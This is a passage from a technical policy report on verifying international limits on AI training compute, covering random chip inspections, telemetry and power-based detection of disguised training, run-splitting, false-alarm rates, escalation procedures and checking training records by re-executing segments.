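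That result holds for the cases Shavit plotted, in which the original run uses up to 20 percent of the operator's chips. Stretching a larger run can make it much harder to catch. Suppose a run uses 90 percent of the chips and all of them hold snapshots. One inspection a month catches the run 90 percent of the time, but only 59 percent of the time if the operator stretches it over many years.

As a run gets longer, the chance that every draw misses approaches e^(−qs), where q is the chance that a single draw hits the original run. Setting this equal to 1 − p gives s = −ln(1 − p)/q, the approximate formula behind the published table. A verifier who uses this formula has at least the promised chance of detection, however long the operator stretches the run. For the operator with 100,000 chips, that means seven inspections a month instead of six.

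The delay also hurts the operator. Parshall calculates that at today's rates of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a run started later with better hardware and methods would overtake it. Under a treaty that slowed progress, the limit would be about two years.

### Using more chips for less time

The opposite plan is to spread the run over so many chips, for so short a time, that most of them never take a snapshot. Inspectors would then often inspect a chip used in the run and find no snapshot of it.

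Shavit proves that spreading a training run over more chips for less time can't lower the chance of detection. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes three days on 385,800 H100s, and only 26 percent of those chips hold a snapshot afterwards. That is still about 100,000 chips, compared with 37,000 after a 30-day run on 38,580. A worldwide sample large enough to detect the 30-day run 90 percent of the time would detect the three-day run 99.8 percent of the time, but only after the operator had the finished model.

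The theorem is right, but the published proof has a mistake. Let g be the factor by which the operator increases the number of chips, so that each works for T/g days, and let b = e^(−fT), the chance that a chip in the original run has no snapshot. The number of incriminating chips is proportional to g(1 − b^(1/g)), and the proof has to show that this never falls as g rises from 1. Shavit gives its derivative as

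1 − b^(1/g) + (1/g) b^(1/g),

which leaves out a factor of ln b in the last term. Because b is less than 1, ln b is negative, so the last term should be subtracting something and it is no longer obvious that the total is positive. The correct derivative is

1 − b^(1/g) + (1/g) b^(1/g) ln b.

If x = b^(1/g), then ln x = (ln b)/g and this derivative becomes 1 − x + x ln x. The expression equals zero at x = 1. Its derivative with respect to x is ln x, which is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so the expression decreases to zero over that range and is positive before x reaches 1. The number of incriminating chips therefore always rises with g, as the theorem requires.

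### Pooling chips between operators

A run can also use chips from several owners. Suppose ten operators each have 100,000 H100s, and each lends 3,858 of them to one run of 10^26 FLOP. If the verifier audits only one operator, inspecting six of its chips gives a 20 percent chance of catching the run.

Treating all operators as one, as Shavit proposes, raises the total number of inspections but hardly changes the burden on each operator. The chance of detection depends on the share of chips inspected, regardless of who owns them. If the verifier inspects six chips a month at each of the ten operators, the chance of catching the pooled run is 89 percent, almost the original target. The worldwide sample is 6.3 chips a month per 100,000, nearly the same rate as for a single operator with that many chips.

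A regulator that looks at companies one at a time might not inspect small ones, even though they could complete a prohibited run together. A 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 38,580 H100s, so a company with 20,000 can't complete it alone, but two such companies can. The verifier should therefore give every registered chip a chance of selection, including those whose owners are too small to break the rule alone.

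Renting creates a similar problem even if the owners don't conspire. A developer could rent 10,000 chips from each of four cloud companies, none of which would know about the others. With a common sample, the verifier would still find the snapshots, but would have to recognise that they came from one run.

A domestic regulator can't take a common sample if some of the chips are abroad. It would need other governments to inspect at the same rate and share what they found.

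### When the choice is not random or secret

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which chips inspectors will choose. If it can predict all of them, it keeps the run off those chips and the chance of detection is zero. If it can predict half, the sample is effectively half as large and the chance of detection falls from 90 to 68 percent.

The operator may suspect the verifier of choosing the chips that hold the most valuable secrets and calling the choice random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a selection method that both sides can check without trusting a single organiser. The method can either pick a fixed number of items or give each item an independent chance of selection. The two options work about equally well for large stocks in which few chips were used for prohibited training, but they differ for small stocks.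 For example, with 100 items, half of them bad, and a 1 percent sampling rate, picking one item finds a bad one 50 percent of the time. Independent selection does so 39.5 percent of the time, partly because it sometimes selects nothing.

Even if inspectors choose chips at random, they have to keep the choice secret until they can secure the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of inspections, though it makes some unannounced visits to enrichment plants. A day is long enough for a datacenter operator to damage a few AI chips and report them as faulty.

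An operator could hide a prohibited run by disabling only a few of the sampled chips. A sample that catches a run 90 percent of the time contains only about 2.3 incriminating chips on average, whether the sample is 6 chips or 1,268. Two dead chips would be obvious in a sample of six from a single operator. In a worldwide sample of 1,268, three to nine chips would already be broken if genuine faults disable 0.2 to 0.7 percent of chips, so two more would not stand out. Inspectors therefore have to collect every broken chip in the sample and try to read its memory.

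### When chips are missing from the registry

C counts only registered chips, so a larger sample doesn't help catch a run on unregistered ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a regime's overall chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part, because a sensible violator will exploit that part.

MIRI's draft treaty exempts clusters below 16 H100-equivalents from registration. Parshall calculates that an operator could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years on about 130 clusters of 16 H100s, using a training method in which separate sites exchange updates only occasionally. If the operator hid each cluster at a business that uses at least five times as much electricity as the cluster, inspectors would have about 235,000 places to search. In addition to the chip inspections, they would have to visit about 2,650 of these places a year for a 95 percent chance of finding one cluster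 within two years, assuming that a visit never overlooks a cluster.

### When inspectors miss tampering

The formula also assumes that an inspector who examines a chip used in a violation will always recognise the violation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which considers how to find nuclear warheads hidden among satellites, adds a term for the probability that one inspection detects a violation if there is one, and the same correction works for chips.

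Suppose the operator disables logging on every chip in the run. There are no snapshots to find, so each draw succeeds only if it picks one of those chips and the inspector notices the tampering. For a worldwide sample of 15,400 a year and a limit of 10^26, the results are:

| Chance of noticing tampering on a chip | Chance of catching the run | Yearly inspections needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 14,700 |
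| 50% | 70% | 29,300 |
| 25% | 45% | 58,700 |
| 10% | 22% | 147,000 |

If inspections miss tampering half the time, the verifier must inspect about twice as many chips, which 30 inspectors could still do at Shavit's pace. More inspections would also produce more false alarms. If inspectors reported tampering on one untampered chip in a thousand, 29,300 inspections a year would lead to about 29 false accusations, each of which could become a diplomatic incident.

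This calculation treats each inspection as a separate chance to notice the damage. That is reasonable if the operator's technicians work unevenly and leave marks on only some chips, but wrong if the operator has one method of tampering that the inspectors' equipment detects either every time or never. If the verifier thinks those two possibilities are equally likely, its real chance of catching the run is about 46 percent, and no number of inspections can raise it above 50. Examining the same chips in a second way would help more. If the second way also had an even chance of detecting the method, independently of the first, the ceiling would rise to 75 percent.

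## Telling prohibited training from permitted work

A complete set of genuine logs still doesn't tell the verifier whether anyone broke the rule. A datacenter may spend its days training small models, adjusting existing ones and answering customers, all of which a limit on large runs allows. The verifier has to turn the logs into a finding in four steps:

1. Classify each chip's work as training, inference (running a finished model to produce answers) or something else.
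2. Link the chips that worked on the same run, including chips at other sites and chips that took the run over later.
3. Add up the FLOP those chips performed.
4. Compare the total with the limit, allowing for error in the measurements.

The second step can determine whether the training was legal. Suppose 3,000 H100s train for ten days at 40 percent utilisation, which comes to 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. This narrowly exceeds the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty if the chips all trained one model, but if they were split evenly among three models, each run used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP and was legal. The logs of any single chip would look the same in both cases.

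The total also needs a margin of error. In the Nvidia engineers' study of 608 training jobs, counters and training software disagreed by an average of 6.2 percentage points when utilisation was about 25 percent, a difference of roughly a quarter. With an error that large, a measured total of 1.04 × 10^24 could mean a true total anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^24. A verifier should treat a total that close to the limit as a reason to examine the training record, not as a finding.

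### Why training leaves a different trace

During inference, a chip runs only the model's forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and an optimiser update, which applies the corrections. Rahman and Tajdari therefore argue that training needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that no disguise can eliminate the extra energy use without stopping the training.

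The extra energy is of limited help in identifying training, because an operator can keep a chip just as busy with inference by giving it more requests. On one type of H100, Rahman and Tajdari compared arithmetic per byte of memory traffic across 286 settings that involved no training, and about 35 percent fell within the range typical of training. Training differs from other work mostly in its pattern over time.

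The optimiser update is the most recognisable part of that pattern. It mainly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's current drops briefly. In a large run, thousands of chips also compute in step, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips used to serve user requests have no such regular cycle, because the serving software continually adds and removes requests.

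Scher and Thiergart considered two other signs. They think the number format is unreliable because developers already train large models in 8-bit precision. Changes to the weights in memory look more promising, and they estimate a monitor to detect them would take less than three years to develop.

Shavit's weight snapshots could provide much the same information. A model that serves customers keeps the same weights for weeks, so chips holding the same part of it would log the same hash repeatedly. Training changes the weights at every update, so snapshots taken at random times would almost never match. The verifier could count repeated hashes without seeing the weights, as long as the firmware hashed only the weights and every copy of the model used the same memory layout.

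### What the classifiers achieve

Rahman and Tajdari ran the largest test so far on ordinary telemetry, taking the nine standard readings once a second. The test covered 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Their classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of simple decision trees.

The classifier labelled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly and mislabelled other work as training in 3.06 percent of cases. When one GPU model was left out of the training examples, the classifier was still at least 99.4 percent accurate on that model, so a regulator may not need fresh examples for each new chip. The examples do need to be varied, because a classifier trained on only one consumer card often did worse than chance on datacenter chips.

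Disguised training is harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari took turns playing the evader and the monitor for five rounds, and tried 20 families of disguise. The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, according to which disguises were in its training data.

| Class of disguise | No disguises seen | Other disguises seen, but not this one | This one seen |
|---|---|---|---|
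| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% | 100% |
| Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% | 100% |
| Combinations of these on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Spreading the disguise over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% | 100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% | 100% |

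The middle column matters most, since a real operator would use a disguise that the verifier hasn't seen. Average accuracy in that column was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent with the last class included. The worst result, 43 percent, came from a family of disguises whose designer could study an earlier version of the classifier. A verifier should therefore keep its classifier as secret as its choice of chips to inspect.

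All these figures apply only if nobody has tampered with the counters. That is a reasonable assumption when a cloud company monitors a tenant who has no control over the underlying machine. If the suspect owns the chips, the results depend on tamper-resistant hardware that does not exist yet. The tests also used at most eight GPUs at once. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate more, but they haven't tested this.

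A probe on the power cable does not rely on the operator's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the supply cable of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models absent from its training data. They sampled the current ten million times a second, but accuracy was still about 95 percent with only one sample in 256.

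Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised using four classes of disguise. They trained the classifier on three classes and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each class. It detected three of the classes at least 99 percent of the time, but the other, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning into permitted work, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current during a single optimiser update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on the models for which they report the slowdown.

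However, their examples of inference were all forward passes of the kind a model makes when reading a prompt, and none showed a model writing an answer, which is much of what a commercial datacenter does. Kimpson ran two published versions of the classifier on new recordings for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The version trained on disguised runs caught every run in which training shared the chip with inference, but labelled all prompt-reading as training. The other version rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden runs. A 97 percent score in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how well the same classifier will work at another site.

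### Listening for the beat of a whole site

Many chips working in step are easier to detect than one. If the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the combined swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, while independent fluctuations would add up to only about 100 times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this difference to look for training in readings from a single meter on a datacenter's power supply.

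The beat of a real run drifts, because every chip waits for the slowest one and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. The method tracks the drifting beat with an algorithm that astronomers use to search for gravitational waves. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows that had no large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Detection fell to 33 percent at one reading a second, the rate of the standard telemetry.

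Only one of eight classes of disguise often defeated the method. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the verifier still caught 87 percent of those runs, but running the test for longer would not have caught most of the rest. The disguise made learning less efficient, so a small test model needed 93 percent more computing to perform as well as it would have without the disguise. Under a FLOP limit, the extra computing is a burden in itself and also makes the run easier to find by other means.

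Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real datacenter, so all of this rests on a model of one, and they had to invent the part that describes inference. A more basic problem is that the meter detects any regular beat, and large batches of inference, fine-tuning, or a small run that the rules allow can all produce one. A verifier can learn from the meter that some group of chips is probably training together, but not which chips they are or how many FLOP they have used.

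### When training looks like serving customers

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference much less useful. A developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Generating the attempts is inference, the same work the chips would do to serve a customer, and it often takes most of the computing.

By a rough calculation, a verifier could miss most of a run's compute if it counts only the chips classified as training. Running a model forwards takes about two FLOP per weight per token, while training takes about six. If a developer generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 FLOP, or 77 percent. Even a perfect classifier would then count only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP as training in a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times MIRI's limit.

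Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that generated text should count towards the limit. If it does count, the verifier has to find out where the text went. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, similarly distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference that feeds a training programme inside the lab, and argues that the effects on governance depend heavily on which of them grows. The two look alike on the chip. Dean and Larsen's ledger would record whether a job's results feed into training, but the company itself reports that information. Weight snapshots would provide a check on it, because chips generating text for reinforcement learning keep receiving new versions of the model.

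### Should a verifier allow training at all?

Some researchers would allow only inference on most chips, so that the verifier doesn't have to recognise or measure training. The operator declares which models it runs, the verifier confirms that a sample of answers came from them, and anything else is a violation. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines a simple way to support such a rule, which is to cap network speed between chips so that they can serve users but can't take part in a large training run. The researchers built a small working version and tested it with both compliant and cheating workloads.

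Reinforcement learning is the weak point here too. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that limits on communication might hardly slow this kind of training, since so much of it is ordinary inference that needs little communication. Its author thinks a verifier would need at least one of three stronger guarantees:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computing or memory
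- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- checks on answers strict enough that less than 0.01 percent of the output could hide anything else

Existing prototypes of the third leave about 1 percent, which is a hundred times too much. The author spent only about a week on the question and later became more optimistic, saying that developers could probably build some of these measures at short notice.

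Others want evidence about every kind of work, including training. The United Nations lists how computing is split between training and inference among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, however, Cankaya expects that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the share of computing used for training would expose covert development, and wants records that identify each pass through a model.

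The choice depends largely on the rule being enforced. An inference-only regime suits an emergency halt, when governments want to stop nearly all training and accept that harmless training will stop too. It suits a FLOP limit badly, because it would also block training that the limit permits, such as a company's work on a model that reads X-rays. An agreement could combine the two approaches by allowing training only on a registered minority of chips, with full training records, and restricting the rest to verified inference. The verifier would then have far fewer training jobs to examine, but would still have to make sure that text generated on the inference chips was not being used in an undeclared training run.

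### Runs split between jobs and companies

An operator can also split a run into pieces that each stay below the limit. Bank customers do the same with cash deposits to avoid having them reported, which is known as structuring. According to the paper *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own datacenters, since it sees all of them. When a run is spread over several companies, none of them sees all of it, so they would have to share customer data without exposing trade secrets or breaking competition law.

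*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a procedure for telling prohibited training from permitted work. The procedure relies on figures that cloud companies mostly collect already, and on companies checking who their customers are.

1. Compare each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that the customer declares as training, or that exceeds all three, counts as training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training".
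2. For each customer, take the jobs that could be training and add up those that ran one after another.
3. Add up jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Add up combinations of the two.
5. Send the customer for inspection if any total exceeds the legal limit, or if the work went fast enough to finish a frontier model within three or four years.

For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, one paper suggests a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for a single job, so that the procedure also detects the pieces of a larger run. The paper argues that disguising a job does little to prevent detection, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs.

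The procedure's criteria for inspection are very broad. A customer that trains 100 unrelated models at 10^24 FLOP each reaches 10^26 and triggers an inspection, although none of the models approached the limit. The speed test is even broader. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP per second, which some 2,600 H100s can deliver at 40 percent utilisation. With a limit of 10^24, the same test would flag anyone using 26 H100s. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a run, and expect few of them because they assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. That assumption doesn't hold for a 10^24 limit, which about 1,000 H100s can reach in a month at 40 percent utilisation.

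The verifier could flag fewer jobs if it had better evidence about what passed between them. A run that continues another has to start from the weights the earlier run produced. The verifier could require each training record to begin either with fresh random weights or with the hash of a model whose own record is on file. A customer with a hundred unrelated runs could then prove, without an inspection, that each had a separate starting point.

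The procedure also checks one customer at a time. Scher and Thiergart warn that, when the adversary is a state, the verifier should assume that all of a cloud company's customers may be working for the same party. Customer names are then useless for linking jobs, so the verifier has to rely on the data the jobs exchange.

That evidence is getting weaker, because Seferis and Fist describe experiments in which separate sites trained a model together with about 500 times less communication than usual. For a model of 100 billion weights that occupies 200 gigabytes, sending all the weights at each of 10,000 updates would move 2 petabytes, and a 500th of that is still 4 terabytes. They expect such a flow to be obvious, because a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world. But 4 terabytes in a month is little compared with the traffic of a site that also serves customers,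 so the verifier needs to know which job sent the data as well as how much left the site. They concede that their method fails if the parts of a model can train almost independently.

The cited experiments used only four servers of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion weights, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that developers could carry out a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites joined by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Rahman (2026) considers developers who spread their hardware across sites to escape monitoring, and recommends countermeasures including tracking chips, forensic accounting and protecting whistleblowers, none of which depends on seeing the traffic between sites.

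### Counting the same operation twice

Once the verifier has linked the chips, it can add up their work, but some operations appear in the logs more than once. To save memory, engineers often have a chip discard intermediate results and compute them again later. If the chip repeats the entire forward pass, training takes eight FLOP per weight per token instead of the six that the usual formula predicts, so the chip's counters read a third higher. After each breakdown, the run also returns to its last saved weights and repeats everything since then.

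Models that share an ancestor cause a different problem because their training histories overlap. Suppose an operator trains a base model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and develops it into two products with another 3 × 10^23 each. Each product's history totals 1.1 × 10^24, just over MIRI's limit. The two histories add up to 2.2 × 10^24, but the chips performed only 1.4 × 10^24 because both histories include the base model. A rule that limits the computing behind each model should count the base model in both histories, but an auditor reconciling those histories with the chip logs should count it once.

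Most of these errors make a run look larger than it was, so they are more likely to cause a false accusation than to hide a violation. The verifier could start from the full total and let the operator subtract repeats it can document. An operator close to the limit would want to claim as many repeats as possible, so each claim needs support from the job's restart log or code.

### How false alarms grow with the number of chips

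Kimpson's supply-current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The real number may be higher, because that alarm came while the chip was idle. For a chip generating text, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* gives an upper bound of 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 15 million a day across the site.

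Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has the same problem. With a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment at a 100,000-chip site with no secret training. If 1,000 of those chips were secretly training, the classifier would flag about 990 of them along with about 3,000 others, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. In the laboratory, 97 percent were correct because most of the runs there were training.

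A verifier can reduce false alarms by counting flags across many chips instead of acting on single ones, since a large training run needs many chips. Suppose 1,000 chips are supposed to be doing the same permitted job. If they are, the classifier would flag about 31 of them by chance, and very rarely more than 50. If they were training undisguised, it would flag nearly all of them. If they were using a disguise that the classifier detects only 43 percent of the time, it would still flag about 430. A verifier that asked questions only when more than 100 chips were flagged would therefore have almost no false alarms from chance and would still notice the run.

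This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent across chips, which is often untrue. If it mistakes a new kind of inference for training, it will do so on all 1,000 chips, as happened with prompt-reading in Kimpson's test. A disguise that works on one chip may also work on every chip. Agreement among chips removes random errors, but the verifier needs examples of each kind of permitted work at the site to remove shared errors. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of harmless signals for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. They also warn that an operator who knows the list could try to make a run resemble something on it.

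Monitors can also combine evidence over time. If the site meter judged each five-minute window separately, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms a day. Instead, it combines the windows into a running score and raises an alarm only when that score would be very unlikely at an innocent site. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, it raised three false alarms.

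### From an alarm to an accusation

An alarm only begins an inquiry. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a secretariat run jointly by the United States and China. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* similarly calls for an agreed series of steps, each requiring the operator to disclose more. A practical version might look like this:

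1. **Query.** The verifier names the chips and the hours in question. The operator preserves the records and answers with job schedules or repair reports.
2. **Sampled records.** The verifier picks hashes from those hours, and the operator opens the matching data in the sealed room at its own site.
3. **Re-execution.** The two sides repeat part of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.
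4. **Chip inspection.** Inspectors examine the suspect chips, in addition to the usual random sample.
5. **Managed access.** Inspectors visit the site under rules that let the host shield unrelated secrets.

Most alarms should be resolved at the first step, which takes one of the operator's staff an hour and reveals little. Each step also needs a deadline. 100,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so a procedure that allows a day for each answer is too slow to stop such a run. It can still establish what happened if the operator has to preserve the evidence from the first query onwards.

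The hardest part is telling a malfunction from cheating. A hash mismatch may mean that the operator replaced a file, but it can also come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or from an error in how the checking software handles an unusual case. Cankaya points out that the audit stops deterring anyone if an operator can blame every anomaly on a fault, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. He wants the procedure to end reliably in a finding of either error or malice, and asks readers how to achieve this. One reader of the LessWrong version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, replied, "I don't see what you'd build to fix attribution."

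Repeated faults can give some evidence of whether an operator is hiding a run. Honest faults occur at rates that both sides can measure during a trial period, and they should not be concentrated in particular jobs. A run of 10^24 FLOP over a month needs about 1,000 H100s, so an operator hiding it behind faults would have to report a great many, most of them on the same machines. An agreement could also avoid the question of intent by basing consequences on the amount of computing left unexplained, whatever the cause. A domestic regulator could fine a company for poor records without proving that it lied. An agreement between states could automatically allow more inspections when the unexplained total is large.

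How many inspections to allow is a political choice, as it was in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley explains that seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some ambiguous tremors. Each visit would have reassured the inspecting side but also given it a chance to spy on the other.

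An AI treaty would face the same bargaining. If it covered 100 large sites and the verifier ran a day-long power-meter test at each one every day, the simulated rate of three false alarms in 2,000 days would produce about 55 false alarms a year. If the treaty allowed seven visits a year, the verifier would have to resolve at least 48 of those alarms in the earlier steps, even if nobody cheated. With three visits, it would have to resolve at least 52. A less sensitive test would produce fewer false alarms but miss more prohibited runs.

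## Testing the training record behind a chip's log

A verifier with a genuine snapshot hash knows that a chip held certain weights at some moment, but not how much training had produced them. The weights could come from the first hour of a small experiment or the last hour of a run far over the limit. The operator therefore has to supply a training record, and the verifier has to test whether the training it describes would have produced those weights.

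Shavit gives four reasons why repeating the whole run won't work as a test of the record. It would take as much computing as the original run, and operators won't want to show anyone their data and settings. Hardware noise makes even two faithful repetitions diverge. Finally, an operator might construct a different record that ends at the same weights. The crudest forgery is to claim that the weights in the snapshot were the run's random starting values and that training had not yet begun.

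### Repeating part of a run

Shavit's design instead repeats short stretches of the run:

1. During training, the operator keeps the code, settings, random seeds and data order, and regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the model's weights. The checkpoint also has to include the optimiser's state, such as its running averages of past corrections, or training can't resume from it properly.
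2. The operator sends the verifier hashes of all this, together with the snapshot hashes from its chips. It may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The verifier picks some segments, each of which runs from one checkpoint to the next.
4. A computer loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.
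5. In the segment during which a chip took its snapshot, the computer also compares the chip's logged share with the matching part of the repeated model.

If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ is the repeated one, the segment passes when

‖W′ − W‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the two. To calculate it, the computer squares the difference for every weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root. ε is a small tolerance.

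The tolerance is necessary because chips round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and each update builds on the rounding errors of the one before.

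The verifier has to set ε high enough for honest records to pass. But if ε is larger than the distance the weights move in a whole segment, a forger can list almost any data for that segment and still pass.

### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a record has n segments of equal length, m of them are false, and the verifier repeats r of them at random. If repeating a false segment always exposes it, the chance of missing every false segment is about (1 − m/n)^r. The table gives the exact chance of catching a false record with 1,000 segments.

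| Segments repeated | Share of original compute | 1 false segment | 10 false | 100 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 30% | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If a tenth of the record is false, repeating 22 segments has a 90 percent chance of exposing the falsehood, whether the record has 1,000 segments or 10,000. The repeats use 2.2 percent of the original compute with 1,000 segments and 0.22 percent with 10,000, so the test takes less compute when the segments are shorter.

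Shorter segments also require more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes, but storage is cheap compared with training. Ten thousand one-terabyte checkpoints would need 10 petabytes of hard drives, or about €180,000 at the price Cankaya and colleagues give.

Choosing segments to check at random works badly when nearly all of the record is true, and an operator who has broken a compute limit may need to falsify very little of it. Suppose a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, has 1,000 segments. The operator deletes segments 201 to 800 and claims that a single segment led from the checkpoint before the gap to the checkpoint after it. The record now has 401 segments that add up to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the limit, and only one of them is false. A verifier who repeats 40 segments at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding the false one.

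The weights would have moved much further in the false segment than in its neighbours, though, so the verifier should compare these distances before choosing which segments to repeat. The operator could make the jump less obvious by spreading it over 90 invented segments, in a record of 490 segments overall, but a verifier who repeated 20 at random would then catch the forgery 98 percent of the time.

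Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combine the two approaches. They re-execute only a few segments and run less compute-intensive tests on every segment. These tests include checking for odd jumps in the distance between checkpoints and in the model's error on data held back from training.

Another test that Scher and Thiergart list relies on models' tendency to memorise recent training data. If the record is accurate, the first checkpoint after a model trains on a document should predict that document unusually well. The test needs only forward passes, so running it on one document in a hundred, using the checkpoints before and after each document, would take about 0.7 percent of the original training compute.

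This test could be especially useful for rules about training data. Suppose an operator trained on banned hacking code but listed harmless text in its place. If the code was spread thinly through the run, every segment would be slightly false, and repeating one might give a difference too small to exceed ε. But the model would show no sign of having memorised the harmless text.

### Why proof of learning is not enough

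The method of saving checkpoints and repeating segments of training comes from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model. The person who trained a model has a record of its training that a thief with a copy of the finished weights lacks. Later papers showed how to forge records that passed the original test.

An audit needs a stronger proof, which Shavit calls a proof of training transcript. Someone who stole a model has to invent a training history from the finished weights and unordered data, whereas the operator has the true record and needs to change only the incriminating parts. The operator may also be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost, for example if it is a government that badly wants a prohibited model.

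Shavit defines a proof of training transcript as a pair of procedures. One sets out how the operator must train and report, and the other is the verifier's test. Together they have to meet three conditions:

- The verifier accepts a true record with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- The test takes at most J units of computing time.
- Nobody can use less than F units of time to turn the true record into a substantially different one that the verifier accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. A substantially different record adds or removes at least δ₃ data points, or has settings that differ by at least δ₄ on some agreed measure.

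A good scheme has a small J and a very large F. The last condition is useful only if δ₂ is close to 1. If δ₂ were small, like δ₁, the definition would rule out only forgeries that almost always succeed, and a scheme that accepted half of all forgeries would count as secure.

Shavit offers no scheme that provably meets this definition and leaves finding one to later research. Forging a record also takes chips, which limits how much computation an operator can devote to it. If those chips are in the registry, they will take snapshots of the forging work, and those snapshots will need records too. A state with a hidden stock of chips would not face this limit.

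The verifier sees only one chip's share of the model, so a forger might also try to match that share and invent the rest. Shavit argues informally that this is probably as hard as forging the whole record. The invented layers would have to send the genuine share exactly the right inputs and corrections at every update, and would need a believable training history of their own. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s leaves about 2,900 snapshots at Shavit's rate, and the false record would also have to fit every one the verifier checks.

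### Making a false record harder to write

The verifier can set training rules that make cheating harder. Shavit would require operators to generate a run's starting weights from a short seed, using a public formula. The verifier can then run the formula and check that the weights match. A 64-bit seed allows about 1.8 × 10^19 sets of starting weights. This is a tiny fraction of the possible values of even a million weights, so trained weights would practically never match one of these sets.

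This rule stops an operator from passing off a snapshot of a trained model as an untrained one, or from presenting one long run as several short ones, each with "starting" weights that came from the run before. The rule exempts runs that build on a model whose own record is on file.

Operators could also commit to their settings and data order before training begins. The chip's firmware would log a hash of this plan, which would prove that the plan predates the snapshots logged after it. To cheat, an operator would need to write a false plan that leads to the logged weights without yet knowing what those weights will be or when the chip will record them.

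Real runs don't always go to plan, because chips fail and engineers change settings or skip data partway through. The operator could log a new commitment before each change. A verifier should look closely at a run with many late changes.

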